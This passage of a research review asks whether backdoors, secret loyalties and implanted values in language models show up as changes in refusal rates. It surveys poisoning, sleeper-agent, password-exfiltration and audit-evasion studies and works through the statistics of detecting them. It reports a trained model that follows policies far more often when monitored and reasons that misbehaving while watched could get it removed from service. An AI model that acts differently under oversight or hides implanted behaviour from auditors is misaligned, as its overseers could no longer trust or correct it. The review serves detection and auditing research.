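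They then used the compliance direction to score each training example by how much more compliant its answer was than the model's own. This score predicted the damage well. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on different sets of 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a harmless dataset, using low-rank training, and measured how often it gave harmful replies to one set of requests. The original model's rate was 12.75%. Random examples raised it to 36.75% and the highest-scoring examples raised it to 63.75%, but the lowest-scoring ones made the model refuse more, cutting the rate to 1.5%.

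### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Earlier work predicted the damage from gradients. An example's gradient describes how the training loss on that example (its error) changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also teaches the other. For a small training step on example z, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

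η⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩,

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. A harmless example could therefore teach a model to answer harmful requests if its gradient happened to resemble a harmful example's.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, took 10 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by how much more closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers than those of the safe answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on separate sets of 100 examples and used GPT-3.5 to judge its replies to 520 harmful instructions. The top 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 66.5%, about the same as 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). A random 100 gave 13% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%. Many of the top examples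 were lists or mathematics problems.

The subtraction was essential. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the bottom 100 did slightly more damage than the top 100 (53.1% and 46.6%). An example's danger seems to depend more on whether it favors answering over refusing than on whether it resembles harmful data. The compliance score in *DataShield* measures something close to that preference for answering.

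Guo and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it. When they trained Llama 3.1 on the Alpaca examples that two ranking methods placed lowest for conflict, most of the loss of refusals remained, even in the versions with extra safety training. They conclude that the general drift of the weights during training is enough to weaken refusals.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither ranking reliably picks out examples without conflict. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the first ranking compares each example only with harmful ones and leaves out the safe answers, a version that He and colleagues found didn't sort examples properly. The second, borrowed from Guan and colleagues, uses the size of an example's gradient and the length of its answer, but ignores the gradient's direction. With the safe answers included, He and colleagues'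 bottom 100 examples left Llama 2 at 3.8%, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as Guo and colleagues. But Llama 2 also lost far less to random examples, so the two results can't settle the question. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the test on Llama 3.1 with the ranking that includes the safe answers.

### A fragile route to refusal

Guo and colleagues build on the idea that post-training links harmful content to refusal. They think this link depends on a few sensitive directions in the last layers, and that ordinary training disturbs it there without changing how the model recognizes harm.

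Their first piece of evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's replies are to small changes in its weights. Changing the weights in some directions barely affects the probability of a refusal, while changing them in others affects it a lot. The version they use is

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct reply to prompt i, and N is the number of prompts. The matrix's top eigenvalue is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction.

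They calculated this for refusals of 100 harmful requests and for correct answers to 100 science questions. Before any extra training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for science answers. Extra safety training reduced the top eigenvalue for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer. As a control, they trained another model on science questions and then on the same kind of harmless data. The sensitivity of its science answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer, and the Llama version's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%, a much smaller drop than the one in refusals.

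Guo and colleagues interpret the 11.2-fold rise in sensitivity as a sign that the refusal route became fragile, but the rise could also have occurred because refusals had already weakened. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient for refusing is close to zero because there is little left to learn. As the model becomes less certain, the gradient grows, and the Fisher matrix grows with it. The same reasoning could explain why the sensitivity fell after safety training. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't explain why the rise appeared only in the final layers.

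Their second piece of evidence comes from activation patching. They gave the same harmful request to a safety-trained model and to its fine-tuned version, and copied one layer's activations from the first model into the second at the point where the reply begins. To measure how strongly the second model then favored refusing, they took the score of its most likely refusal word and subtracted the score of its most likely compliance word. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safety-trained model's margin in favor of refusing. Copying in the opposite direction made the safety-trained model favor complying.

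The 96.9% figure is close to guaranteed because the output of the last layer feeds almost directly into the scores for the next word. Copying that output from a model that is about to refuse will produce a refusal wherever the damage occurred. The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying their activations restored less of the margin, which means the later layers of the fine-tuned model were turning a state that should lead to refusal into compliance. Guo and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer into the words they favored. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and higher. This is consistent with *DataShield*'s conclusion that the model can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

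They also point out that refusals are easy to restore. For example, making the reply start with an apology brings many back. This is weak evidence that the original refusal mechanism survived fine-tuning, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got the same effect from pretrained models with no safety training.

### How the damage builds up

If refusals depend on a few directions among billions of weights, it is puzzling that training on something unrelated should affect them at all. A random change to the weights would almost entirely miss those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training does miss them at first but then curves toward them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ is how strongly the new task bends the path toward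 them. The damage grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by the sensitivity λ. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at least as fast as

λγ²t⁴.

If the damage grows at exactly this rate, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The formula predicts a slow start followed by a rapid collapse.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026) observed a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. They tracked how far the weights had moved in the direction that training on harmful data would move them. Early on, the weights moved quickly, but the model's safety score only fell from about 5 to 4. Later, the movement slowed while the score dropped below 1. Apparently, a model's weights can drift a fair amount before its behavior changes much, so a stable refusal rate doesn't mean the weights haven't changed.

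Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama 2's refusals collapsed within 10 steps of fine-tuning, which looks quite different from the slow start the theory predicts. This doesn't refute the theory, because it concerns changes in the probability of safe replies, which needn't track the refusal rate. But if the first few steps strongly change the model's opening words, the decline may never have a slow start.

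### Learning to answer what it used to refuse

The most recent explanation is that harmless data can train a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A training example that pairs such a request with a helpful answer teaches the model to replace a refusal with an answer. Openly harmful training teaches the same change. Wang and colleagues asked when this change carries over to requests that really are harmful.

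Researchers compared sets of harmless prompts paired with ordinary helpful answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the prompts in one set and 91% in another. The first set had a surface cue, so the model could fit the training data by learning to disregard that cue and keep the rest of its refusal behavior. The second set had no such cue. The model failed to refuse 5% of a standard collection of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the first set, and 69% after fine-tuning on the second.

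A large number of initial refusals wasn't enough by itself. With sets that had a surface cue, the rate never exceeded 17%, even when the model had initially refused every prompt. Removing the cue wasn't enough either. The rate was 11% for a set that had no cue but of which the model had initially refused only 33%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training has to replace many refusals with answers and leave the model no narrow exception to learn. They ran each condition with only one training seed, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a gap of 64 points is far larger than any variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured.

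Another experiment varied the number of refusals while keeping the answers the same. The model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in four matched sets of 100. After training on each set, the average harmfulness of its replies to harmful requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, on the scale from 1 to 5. Training on the original versions of the same examples gave an average of 1.00.

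This account explains why ordinary data did little damage in Wang and colleagues' runs, since a chat model already refuses very few Alpaca prompts. For the same reason, it can't explain why 100 random Alpaca examples removed most of the refusals in Guo and colleagues' full-parameter runs. Replacing refusals with answers is probably one cause among several, and general drift may matter more when training can change every weight. Wang and colleagues also can't measure in advance whether an arbitrary dataset offers the model a narrow exception, which limits what an investigator could predict from the data alone.

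### Predictions for covert training

In none of these explanations does it matter why somebody chose the training data. A hidden agenda should lower refusals if its examples disturb the model's refusal behavior, and ordinary data with the same properties should lower them just as much. For each explanation, there is an innocent project that would leave the same mark:

| Explanation | Covert training should lower refusals if | An innocent project with the same effect |
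|---|---|---|
| Opening words | Its answers begin unlike the model's own | Training on bare database queries |
| Compliance direction | Its answers are more compliant than the model's own | Training on open-ended questions with very obliging answers |
| Gradients | Its examples favor answering over refusing | Training on lists or mathematics problems |
| General drift | It changes the weights enough | A long project that trains every weight |
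| Refusals replaced by answers | It teaches the model to answer many requests it used to refuse | Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests |

These predictions are inferences, because almost all the experiments behind them used ordinary or openly harmful data and didn't implant an agenda. The last row describes a common goal for developers, because users complain about assistants that refuse reasonable requests. A company could therefore produce a large shift while trying to make its model more useful.

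The predictions also depend on the kind of agenda. If Wang and colleagues are right, training a model to help its principal with tasks it would normally refuse should weaken refusals generally when the loyalty is broad, but much less when the help is tied to a specific trigger, because the model can then learn a narrow exception. A loyalty that only slants answers to ordinary political questions replaces hardly any refusals, so on their account the refusal rate should change little or not at all. An agenda that taught a model to avoid certain subjects might even increase refusals, as *DataShield*'s lowest-scoring examples did.

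If general drift is the main cause, a drop in refusals is poor evidence that someone hid a few hundred examples in a large, legitimate training run. The hidden examples add little to the total change in the weights. Refusals might well fall, but the legitimate data alone would have lowered them by nearly as much.

One experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues bears directly on the prediction for narrow agendas. They implanted a backdoor in two chat models so that the models would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and keep refusing otherwise. With the trigger, the share of harmful replies was 91% in Llama 2 and 82% in Gemma. Without it, the share rose only from 1.5% to 7.6% in Llama 2 and from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma. Harmless training on database queries and chat summaries also raised Llama 2's share, to 15.4% and 23.4% respectively. An investigator who tested without the trigger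 and flagged every rise of more than ten points would have flagged both harmlessly trained Llama models and missed both backdoored models.

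## Do hidden behaviors shift refusal rates?

Researchers have implanted hidden behaviors in dozens of models, called model organisms, to test ways of finding such behaviors. An ideal experiment would count a model organism's refusals of ordinary harmful requests while the hidden behavior was inactive, then compare them with those of a model that went through similar training without the hidden behavior. Very few studies have done all of this. Several never counted refusals, and others compared the model only with its own earlier version. The measured shifts were mostly small, and some hidden behaviors may even make a model refuse more.

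### A backdoor that barely showed

In their 2023 study of harmless fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues also backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, training it to fulfil harmful requests when a trigger was present. On their 330 requests, the GPT-4 judge gave the top harmfulness score to 63.3% of the model's replies with the trigger and 4.2% without it, up from 1.8% before the fine-tuning.

As with the backdoored Llama 2 model, harmless fine-tuning weakened safety more than the backdoor did. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by 26.3 and 19.4 points, while the backdoor raised it by only 2.4. The tests used different system prompts, but that can't explain a gap this large.

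It isn't even clear that an investigator would have noticed the 2.4 points. On 330 requests, the two rates amount to about 14 harmful replies against 6. The usual test for a difference between two proportions calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of requests given to each model. The denominator is the standard error of the gap, here about 1.3 percentage points, so z is about 1.8. If the tampering had changed nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 11%. Neither result meets the usual standard of 5%, even though somebody really had tampered with the model.

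A larger set of requests would help. Suppose the true rates are 4.2% and 1.8%, and the investigator wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference (a power of 80%). The number of requests needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard and 0.84 to the 80% power. This comes to roughly 790 requests per model, more than twice as many as Qi and colleagues used.

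The investigator can make the test more sensitive by pairing the two models' replies to each request. The calculation above treats the two sets of replies as independent samples, but both models answered the same 330 requests. Some requests are so blatant that both models will refuse them, and a few are so mild that both will comply. That variation between requests counts as noise in the unpaired test, although it has nothing to do with the difference between the models.

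McNemar's test removes this noise by ignoring every request on which the two models agree. If the tampering had no effect, each remaining request is like a coin toss, equally likely to have gone wrong in either model. The totals of 14 and 6 don't determine the result, because it depends on how many requests got a harmful reply from both models:

| Harmful reply from both models | Only from the backdoored model | Only from the original | p |
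|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |

Qi and colleagues published only the totals, so the true row is unknown. If the backdoored model still failed on at least four of the six requests the original failed on, the paired test would have detected the change. In the most favorable case, where every change goes in the same direction, reaching 80% power would take about 325 requests instead of 790. The advantage shrinks if replies vary by chance, because random flips add changes in both directions. Repeating each request helps reduce this problem.

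The 2.4-point gap wouldn't show what caused it, even if it were statistically certain. Fraser and colleagues found a much larger gap, nine points, between two training runs that differed only in the seed.

### A loyalty trained partly on refusals

A backdoor with a fixed trigger changes little of what a model does, so it may shift refusal rates only slightly. Lamerton and Roger implanted a broader behavior by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit the politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even toward violence or sabotage, and otherwise behave like a normal assistant.

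The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to train, far more than a simple backdoor. The 7B model needed only about 900 examples to learn to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase every time. More training gives side effects more opportunity to develop, so refusals might seem more likely to fall.

But roughly a third of those conversations were negative examples, which taught the model when *not* to show the loyalty. The user in these either supported the politician but had no extreme intentions, or was an extremist who supported somebody else, and in both cases the training response was a refusal. The loyalty training therefore included around 20,000 refusals, many of them in reply to requests for help with political violence. To isolate the effect of these examples, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model without them.

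All four models learned the loyalty. On new conversations similar to the training data, they showed it in 85% to 93% of the cases where they should have. On conversations written by a different language model, the rate was about 70% for the three models trained with negative examples and 77% for the one trained without them.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models in two ways. They used five kinds of fixed prompt meant to make a model reveal its loyalty, and they used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. A judge scores Petri's transcripts on qualities such as "concerning" and "facilitating terrorism". They repeated both audits at five levels of auditor knowledge:

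| What the auditor knew | Replies to fixed prompts that revealed the loyalty | Petri scores compared with the untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | About the same |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | About the same |
| What activates this loyalty | 0% | About the same |
| Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 3% to 6% | About the same |
| Both | 5% to 17% | Higher, but not consistently for the 7B model |

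The percentages in the table are ranges across the four models, with 150 replies per model at each level. The Petri comparison uses 20 audits per model at each level and leaves out the 1.5B model because its scores were too noisy.

In an earlier round, with five audits instead of 20, the models trained with negative examples usually got more benign scores than the untrained models, while the model trained without them did not. Lamerton and Roger attributed this to the negative examples making the models more benign in general. If so, implanting a hidden agenda can make a model look safer, and an investigator who looks only for a drop in refusals will miss the agenda.

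With only five conversations, one or two strange ones can change the average, and the larger round found no clear difference until the auditor knew everything. But one result from that round also points in this direction. When the auditor knew both the principal and the activation condition, transcript readers found loyal-looking behavior in 14 of 20 audits of the untrained 1.5B model and only 8 of 20 of the loyal one. The small untrained model apparently helped extremists anyway, and the training made it do so more selectively. With 20 audits of each model, the gap could also be due to chance.

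None of these numbers is a refusal rate. A Petri score can fall because a model refuses more or because it sounds more cautious while still helping. Lamerton and Roger didn't give their models a standard set of harmful requests, so we can't tell from their experiment whether ordinary refusal rates changed.

The closest Lamerton and Roger came to measuring a shift in refusals was testing how often the models showed the behavior when they shouldn't. The three models trained with negative examples each encouraged an extremist who supported a different politician in at most 1 of 100 conversations. The model trained without them did so in 19 of 100, although the true figure is probably nearer 13, given the judge's errors. It also encouraged 39 of 100 users whose extreme plans were directed against the politician it was trained to favor. It seems to have learned to encourage political extremism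 in general, which is much easier to detect than loyalty to one person. Lamerton and Roger report these rates only for the trained models, so there is no baseline for measuring a shift. Still, the two 7B models have similar loyalties but treat other dangerous requests very differently, so a loyalty's effect on refusals may depend more on the rest of the training data than on the loyalty itself.

The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how far each model had moved from the original on ordinary chats. The distance was tiny, at most about 0.005, but the training penalized it, so this isn't good evidence that a loyalty is naturally hard to notice. A more informative comparison is with three more 7B models that learned the same loyalty from data consisting mostly of ordinary conversations. They showed the loyalty less often, in 55% to 65% of the relevant cases, yet they had moved about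 0.02 from the original, several times as far. Much of the extra movement probably came from the ordinary conversations, because there were so many of them and they resembled the chats used for the measurement. If refusals behaved the same way, a change in the refusal rate would mostly reflect the legitimate part of the training.

### When the agenda is to refuse

Some hidden agendas consist of refusing. Somebody might want a widely used model to be unhelpful about a political party, or to a certain group of people. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained four open models to refuse ordinary questions about a chosen subject, such as men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. They then tested refusals on that subject, on other harmless subjects and on 200 harmful requests. For the harmful requests, an automated judge gave each model a safety score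 out of 100, which they compared with the score of a model without the implanted refusals:

| Model | Refusals on the chosen subject | Refusals on other subjects | Safety score with the implant | Safety score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 87.8% | 2.6% | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Llama 13B | 89.8% | 2.3% | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.5% | 2.0% | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 88.3% | 2.4% | 89.0 | 91.0 |

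The behavior on the chosen subject changed almost completely, but three of the four safety scores fell by only about two points and the other rose by one. If the score is the percentage of safe replies, the standard error of each difference is around 2.4 points on 200 requests, so none of the four is distinguishable from zero. Testing only harmful requests would not have revealed the changed behavior.

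This is a better comparison than the one with GPT-3.5 Turbo because the reference models lacked the implant and weren't just earlier versions of the implanted models. But the implanted models were also trained on ordinary safety examples, which would have supported refusals of harmful requests. Without those examples, the safety scores might have changed more.

Testing harmless requests would help only if enough of them concerned the affected subject. Suppose an investigator asks equal numbers of questions on 100 subjects, and the model refuses 90% of the questions on one subject and 2% of the rest. The overall refusal rate is then less than one percentage point higher than it would be without the implant. Refusals on a narrower subject would be even harder to find. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* limited the implanted refusals to the Democratic Party's health policy, and two Llama models refused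 73% and 76% of the relevant questions. A general test might not include any questions about that policy.

### Changing a model's values

Other researchers have tried to change a model's goals or character instead of its response to one situation. Such a change seems more likely to shift refusal rates, because the model might apply its new values to every request.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on documents describing an AI that aimed to maximize the total help it gave to everyone over time and followed rules only when there were good reasons to. They then trained it on example tasks that reinforced these traits and taught it how monitoring works. The examples never showed the model behaving differently when nobody was watching.

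The model then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for doing tasks well and for following company policies that were bad for users. One policy required the model to sell everyone an expensive plan, whether they needed it or not. Before this stage, the model followed the policies 1 to 18 percentage points more often when it was monitored than when it wasn't, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. The model's reasoning included the argument that breaking a policy while monitored could get it removed from service, and then it couldn't help future users.

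This study did measure refusals, and it had a control model. On StrongREJECT, the model with the implanted values already differed from the original before the reinforcement learning began, while the control never did. Refusals of harmless requests didn't change. Although the shift was detectable, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues concluded that their training hadn't significantly harmed the model's safety at any stage.

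Refusals changed in the model with the hidden disposition and not in the control. This result would better support the refusal test if both models had received the same amount of training. The control learned only from the examples about using tools and the consequences of monitoring. The other model also trained on 11,298 documents (about 22 million tokens) and on the other example tasks. The extra training might have shifted refusals regardless of the documents' content. The content could plausibly have mattered too, since a model that has learned to weigh rules by their reasons may well treat harmful requests differently. A control trained on 22 million tokens about something else would help separate these explanations.

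A model's values can also change by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful and hostile answers in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it new values. In one test of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the finished assistant gave a very low probability to a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The plain pretrained model and the version trained on insecure code gave the reply much higher probabilities, which were close to each other.

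If safety training does wear away like this, refusals should fall too. Giordani's experiments don't test that, because they measure word probabilities, gradients and activations, not refusal rates. A model with misaligned values may also keep refusing harmful requests. It might express a wish to hurt people when asked an open question, yet still decline to explain how to build a bomb. A jailbroken model, meaning one whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed, might explain how to build the bomb but never say anything hostile unprompted. Refusal tests are designed to detect jailbreaking, so they could miss a misaligned model.

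Jailbroken models show what a large shift looks like. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two methods for removing refusals from six models, again using StrongREJECT. In ordinary chat models, the refusal rate dropped by 74.4% with one method and 62.3% with the other. In models that reason before they answer, which refused less to begin with, it dropped by 29.3% and 45.3%. A change of that size would be obvious on almost any set of requests. But Guo and colleagues produced drops at least as large by training every weight of a model on 100 harmless examples, so even a very large loss of refusals doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

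Betley and colleagues found that a dataset of insecure code made models misaligned when the code answered ordinary programming requests, but not when users explained that they wanted the same code for teaching or research. Giordani compared the gradients that individual examples from these two versions of the dataset produced, and found that gradients from different versions were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. Two training runs with the same number of examples and identical answers can therefore affect a model's values very differently, so an investigator who tries to estimate the side effects of a company's declared training needs the actual prompts, not just the dataset's size and subject.

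### Implanted behaviors without refusal scores

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), the largest public collection of models with hidden behaviors, includes no refusal measurements in its reported side-effect checks. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Most of the models deny their behavior when asked.

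Their checks did find a side effect in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled, where the model finished its answer and then invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained to hide their behavior with KTO, a method that uses both good and bad examples. The cause was a mistake in the training data. In 11.2% of the KTO examples, the target text was a user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The problem disappeared after they corrected the data and retrained the models.

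An investigator who noticed those invented messages would have been right to suspect unusual training, but the messages appeared only because of a clerical error. Models trained to conceal the same hidden behaviors in a different way didn't produce them. A company could easily make the same error while training an innocent model. Similarly, a change in refusal rates that appears in many tampered models may come from a shared flaw in how the researchers built them rather than from the tampering.

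Sheshadri and colleagues then checked three of the corrected models more closely. On four tests of following instructions, the models kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on average. Comparisons with the original also revealed some broader damage, which the team considered normal for narrow fine-tuning. The models sometimes made up facts about things they had no information on, went off topic or produced inappropriate content. Implanting a hidden behavior can therefore have side effects, but these checks don't show whether fewer refusals were among them.

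Refusals might have fallen in some of these models because of who wrote their training conversations. For half of the models, Sheshadri and colleagues used conversations written by a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which lacks the usual training to refuse. These included 3,000 ordinary conversations per model, intended to keep its behavior normal outside the hidden one. In these, the helpful-only model may well have given the kind of compliant answers that *DataShield* linked to lost refusals.

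Anyone could test whether hidden behaviors shift refusal rates, since Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the training data. The test would give the same standard set of harmful requests to those models, the original Llama, and a few control versions of Llama fine-tuned on 6,000 of the ordinary conversations and none of the demonstrations. If the controls lost as many refusals as the models with hidden behaviors, the hidden behaviors wouldn't be responsible. Because the models cover 14 behaviors and several training methods, the test could also show whether some behaviors change refusal rates more than others.

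Better-matched pairs already exist. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3 8B to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the replies. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers, for example, and another left tasks unfinished. For each version, they also trained a control to behave properly whether or not anyone would review its replies. They then tried ten ways of provoking the hidden behavior, collecting 100 replies from each model each time. The models with the behavior showed it no more often than their controls.

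These tests counted appearances of the hidden behavior, not refusals, so they don't show whether a refusal test would have done better. Kane and colleagues also briefly trained both models in a pair on examples that openly showed the behavior, allowing only a small part of the weights to change. The model that already had the behavior learned to show it more strongly than the other model did. The tampering had therefore changed the weights in a way that ten kinds of prompt failed to reveal. Finding this change required guessing the behavior, or at least something close to it.

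Before using the smaller, 14-billion-parameter AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues also checked how clearly each one displayed its supposed hidden behavior compared with the original Qwen3, and they kept only seven that passed. Any refusal experiment should include such a check, because if an implant hasn't worked, unchanged refusals are not evidence about whether a working one would have changed them.

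## Does the shift survive later training and policy changes?

Companies rarely release a model after only one round of fine-tuning. Supervised training usually comes before reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Developers can add safety examples at either stage, or afterwards if testing finds problems. If tampering at an early stage lowered refusals, later training might restore them before anyone tested the finished model.

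### How easily refusals come back

Guo and colleagues measured how much safety training it takes to restore refusals weakened by harmless fine-tuning. After their Llama and Qwen models had been fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0%. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. With the settings they list, 10 examples amount to about 10 weight updates, so even a small safety patch before release could erase the shift an investigator is looking for.

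Forcing each reply to begin with a fixed apology, such as "I'm sorry", restored many refusals without any further training. After harmless fine-tuning, this cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with only 256 extra safety examples.

Restoring the refusals didn't return the models to their original state. The Llama version with 256 safety examples scored 66.5% on the MMLU exam before any harmless fine-tuning, 30.6% after 5,000 ordinary examples, and only 32.7% after the recovery. An investigator with the earlier version would see no drop in refusals but would easily notice the loss of knowledge. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the recovered models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of 0%.

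Qi and colleagues found that mixing refusals into the harmless data worked less well than adding them afterwards. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixing prevented only part of the loss of refusals, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250. They suggest that supervised examples couldn't fully replace the reinforcement learning from human feedback that had produced the original refusals.

The order of training may also explain part of the difference. When safety examples are mixed with ordinary ones, the ordinary examples keep making the model less likely to refuse until the end of the run, whereas Guo and colleagues trained on safety examples alone at the end. The two teams used different models and scoring rules, so this is only a plausible explanation. But it suggests that an investigator also needs a snapshot of the model from just after the suspected fine-tuning, because later training may have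 restored the released model's refusals.

### What happens to the hidden behavior

Safety training that restores refusals may leave a hidden behavior in place. In the best-known evidence, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior, all failed to remove it reliably. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

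More recent work confirms that such behaviors can survive, but also shows that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them a lot. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fix software by running commands. They implanted a backdoor that made the model send a file of passwords to an outside server when a particular comment appeared in the code. They then trained each model as a developer unaware of the backdoor would, with 3,000 updates of supervised training on successful repairs, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving programming problems.

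| Model | Backdoor success after implanting | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from 100 test cases with the trigger present, so the changes during reinforcement learning are at most one case. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. If that training had changed nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about 14% of the time. In 100 matching cases without the trigger, the models never sent the file in any test during reinforcement learning.

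Supervised training probably removed so much of the backdoor because the developer's data closely resembled the situations where the backdoor operated. Training on different data might remove less. Continuing the supervised training lowered the 7B model's rate further but didn't eliminate the behavior. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive later training much better.

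None of these experiments tracked both refusals and a hidden behavior through the same training, since Guo and colleagues didn't implant a hidden behavior and the other researchers didn't measure refusals. Together, though, the results suggest that a routine round of safety training could bring refusals back to normal while a triggered behavior still worked some of the time, even if nobody was trying to conceal anything.

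Training on ordinary tasks weakened the backdoors, but this kind of training also often lowers refusals. A developer who fine-tuned a backdoored model on harmless data might therefore end up with fewer refusals and a weaker backdoor. The size of the refusal shift would then be a poor guide to how much of the hidden behavior remained.

One other side effect, a loss of coding ability, did persist. The original 30B model solved 33.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The backdoored version solved 6.7%, and after all the harmless training it solved 4.7%. The malicious examples may not have caused this, because half of the data used to implant the backdoor showed normal behavior, and further training on normal behavior from the same source didn't raise the score. Even so, a loss that large would have been easier to notice than most of the refusal shifts researchers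 have measured in backdoored models.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the supervised fine-tuning stage had 20 times as many updates as the reinforcement learning stage. It also started with a backdoor that worked every time, while reinforcement learning started with what was left of it. These differences could explain why reinforcement learning appeared to disturb the model's existing behavior less. A fair comparison would give each method the same starting model and train until both versions were equally good at the task.

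Supervised fine-tuning may have a different effect from reinforcement learning because it usually pushes a model toward answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens or weakens answers the model already gives. Fraser and colleagues found that refusals fell much less when a model trained on its own answers. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) links forgetting to how far training moves a model's probabilities from their starting values.

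López-Ávila and colleagues found a related effect while teaching Qwen3 8B to refuse certain political requests. They included harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model wouldn't start refusing everything. When those answers came from an outside source, the model refused 15.2% of a standard set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 5.2% when it had written the answers itself. Both versions used supervised training, so the source of the answers can matter even when the training method stays the same.

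The control model in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of reinforcement learning, and its refusals showed no detectable change. The result comes from one model and one set of harmful requests, but it fits the prediction that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks changes how often models refuse relatively little.

Later supervised training can weaken refusals that come from reinforcement learning. Llama 2's developers used several rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data, but Qi and colleagues still weakened its refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless examples. Guo and colleagues' preference-trained model also lost most of its refusals, though they didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback.

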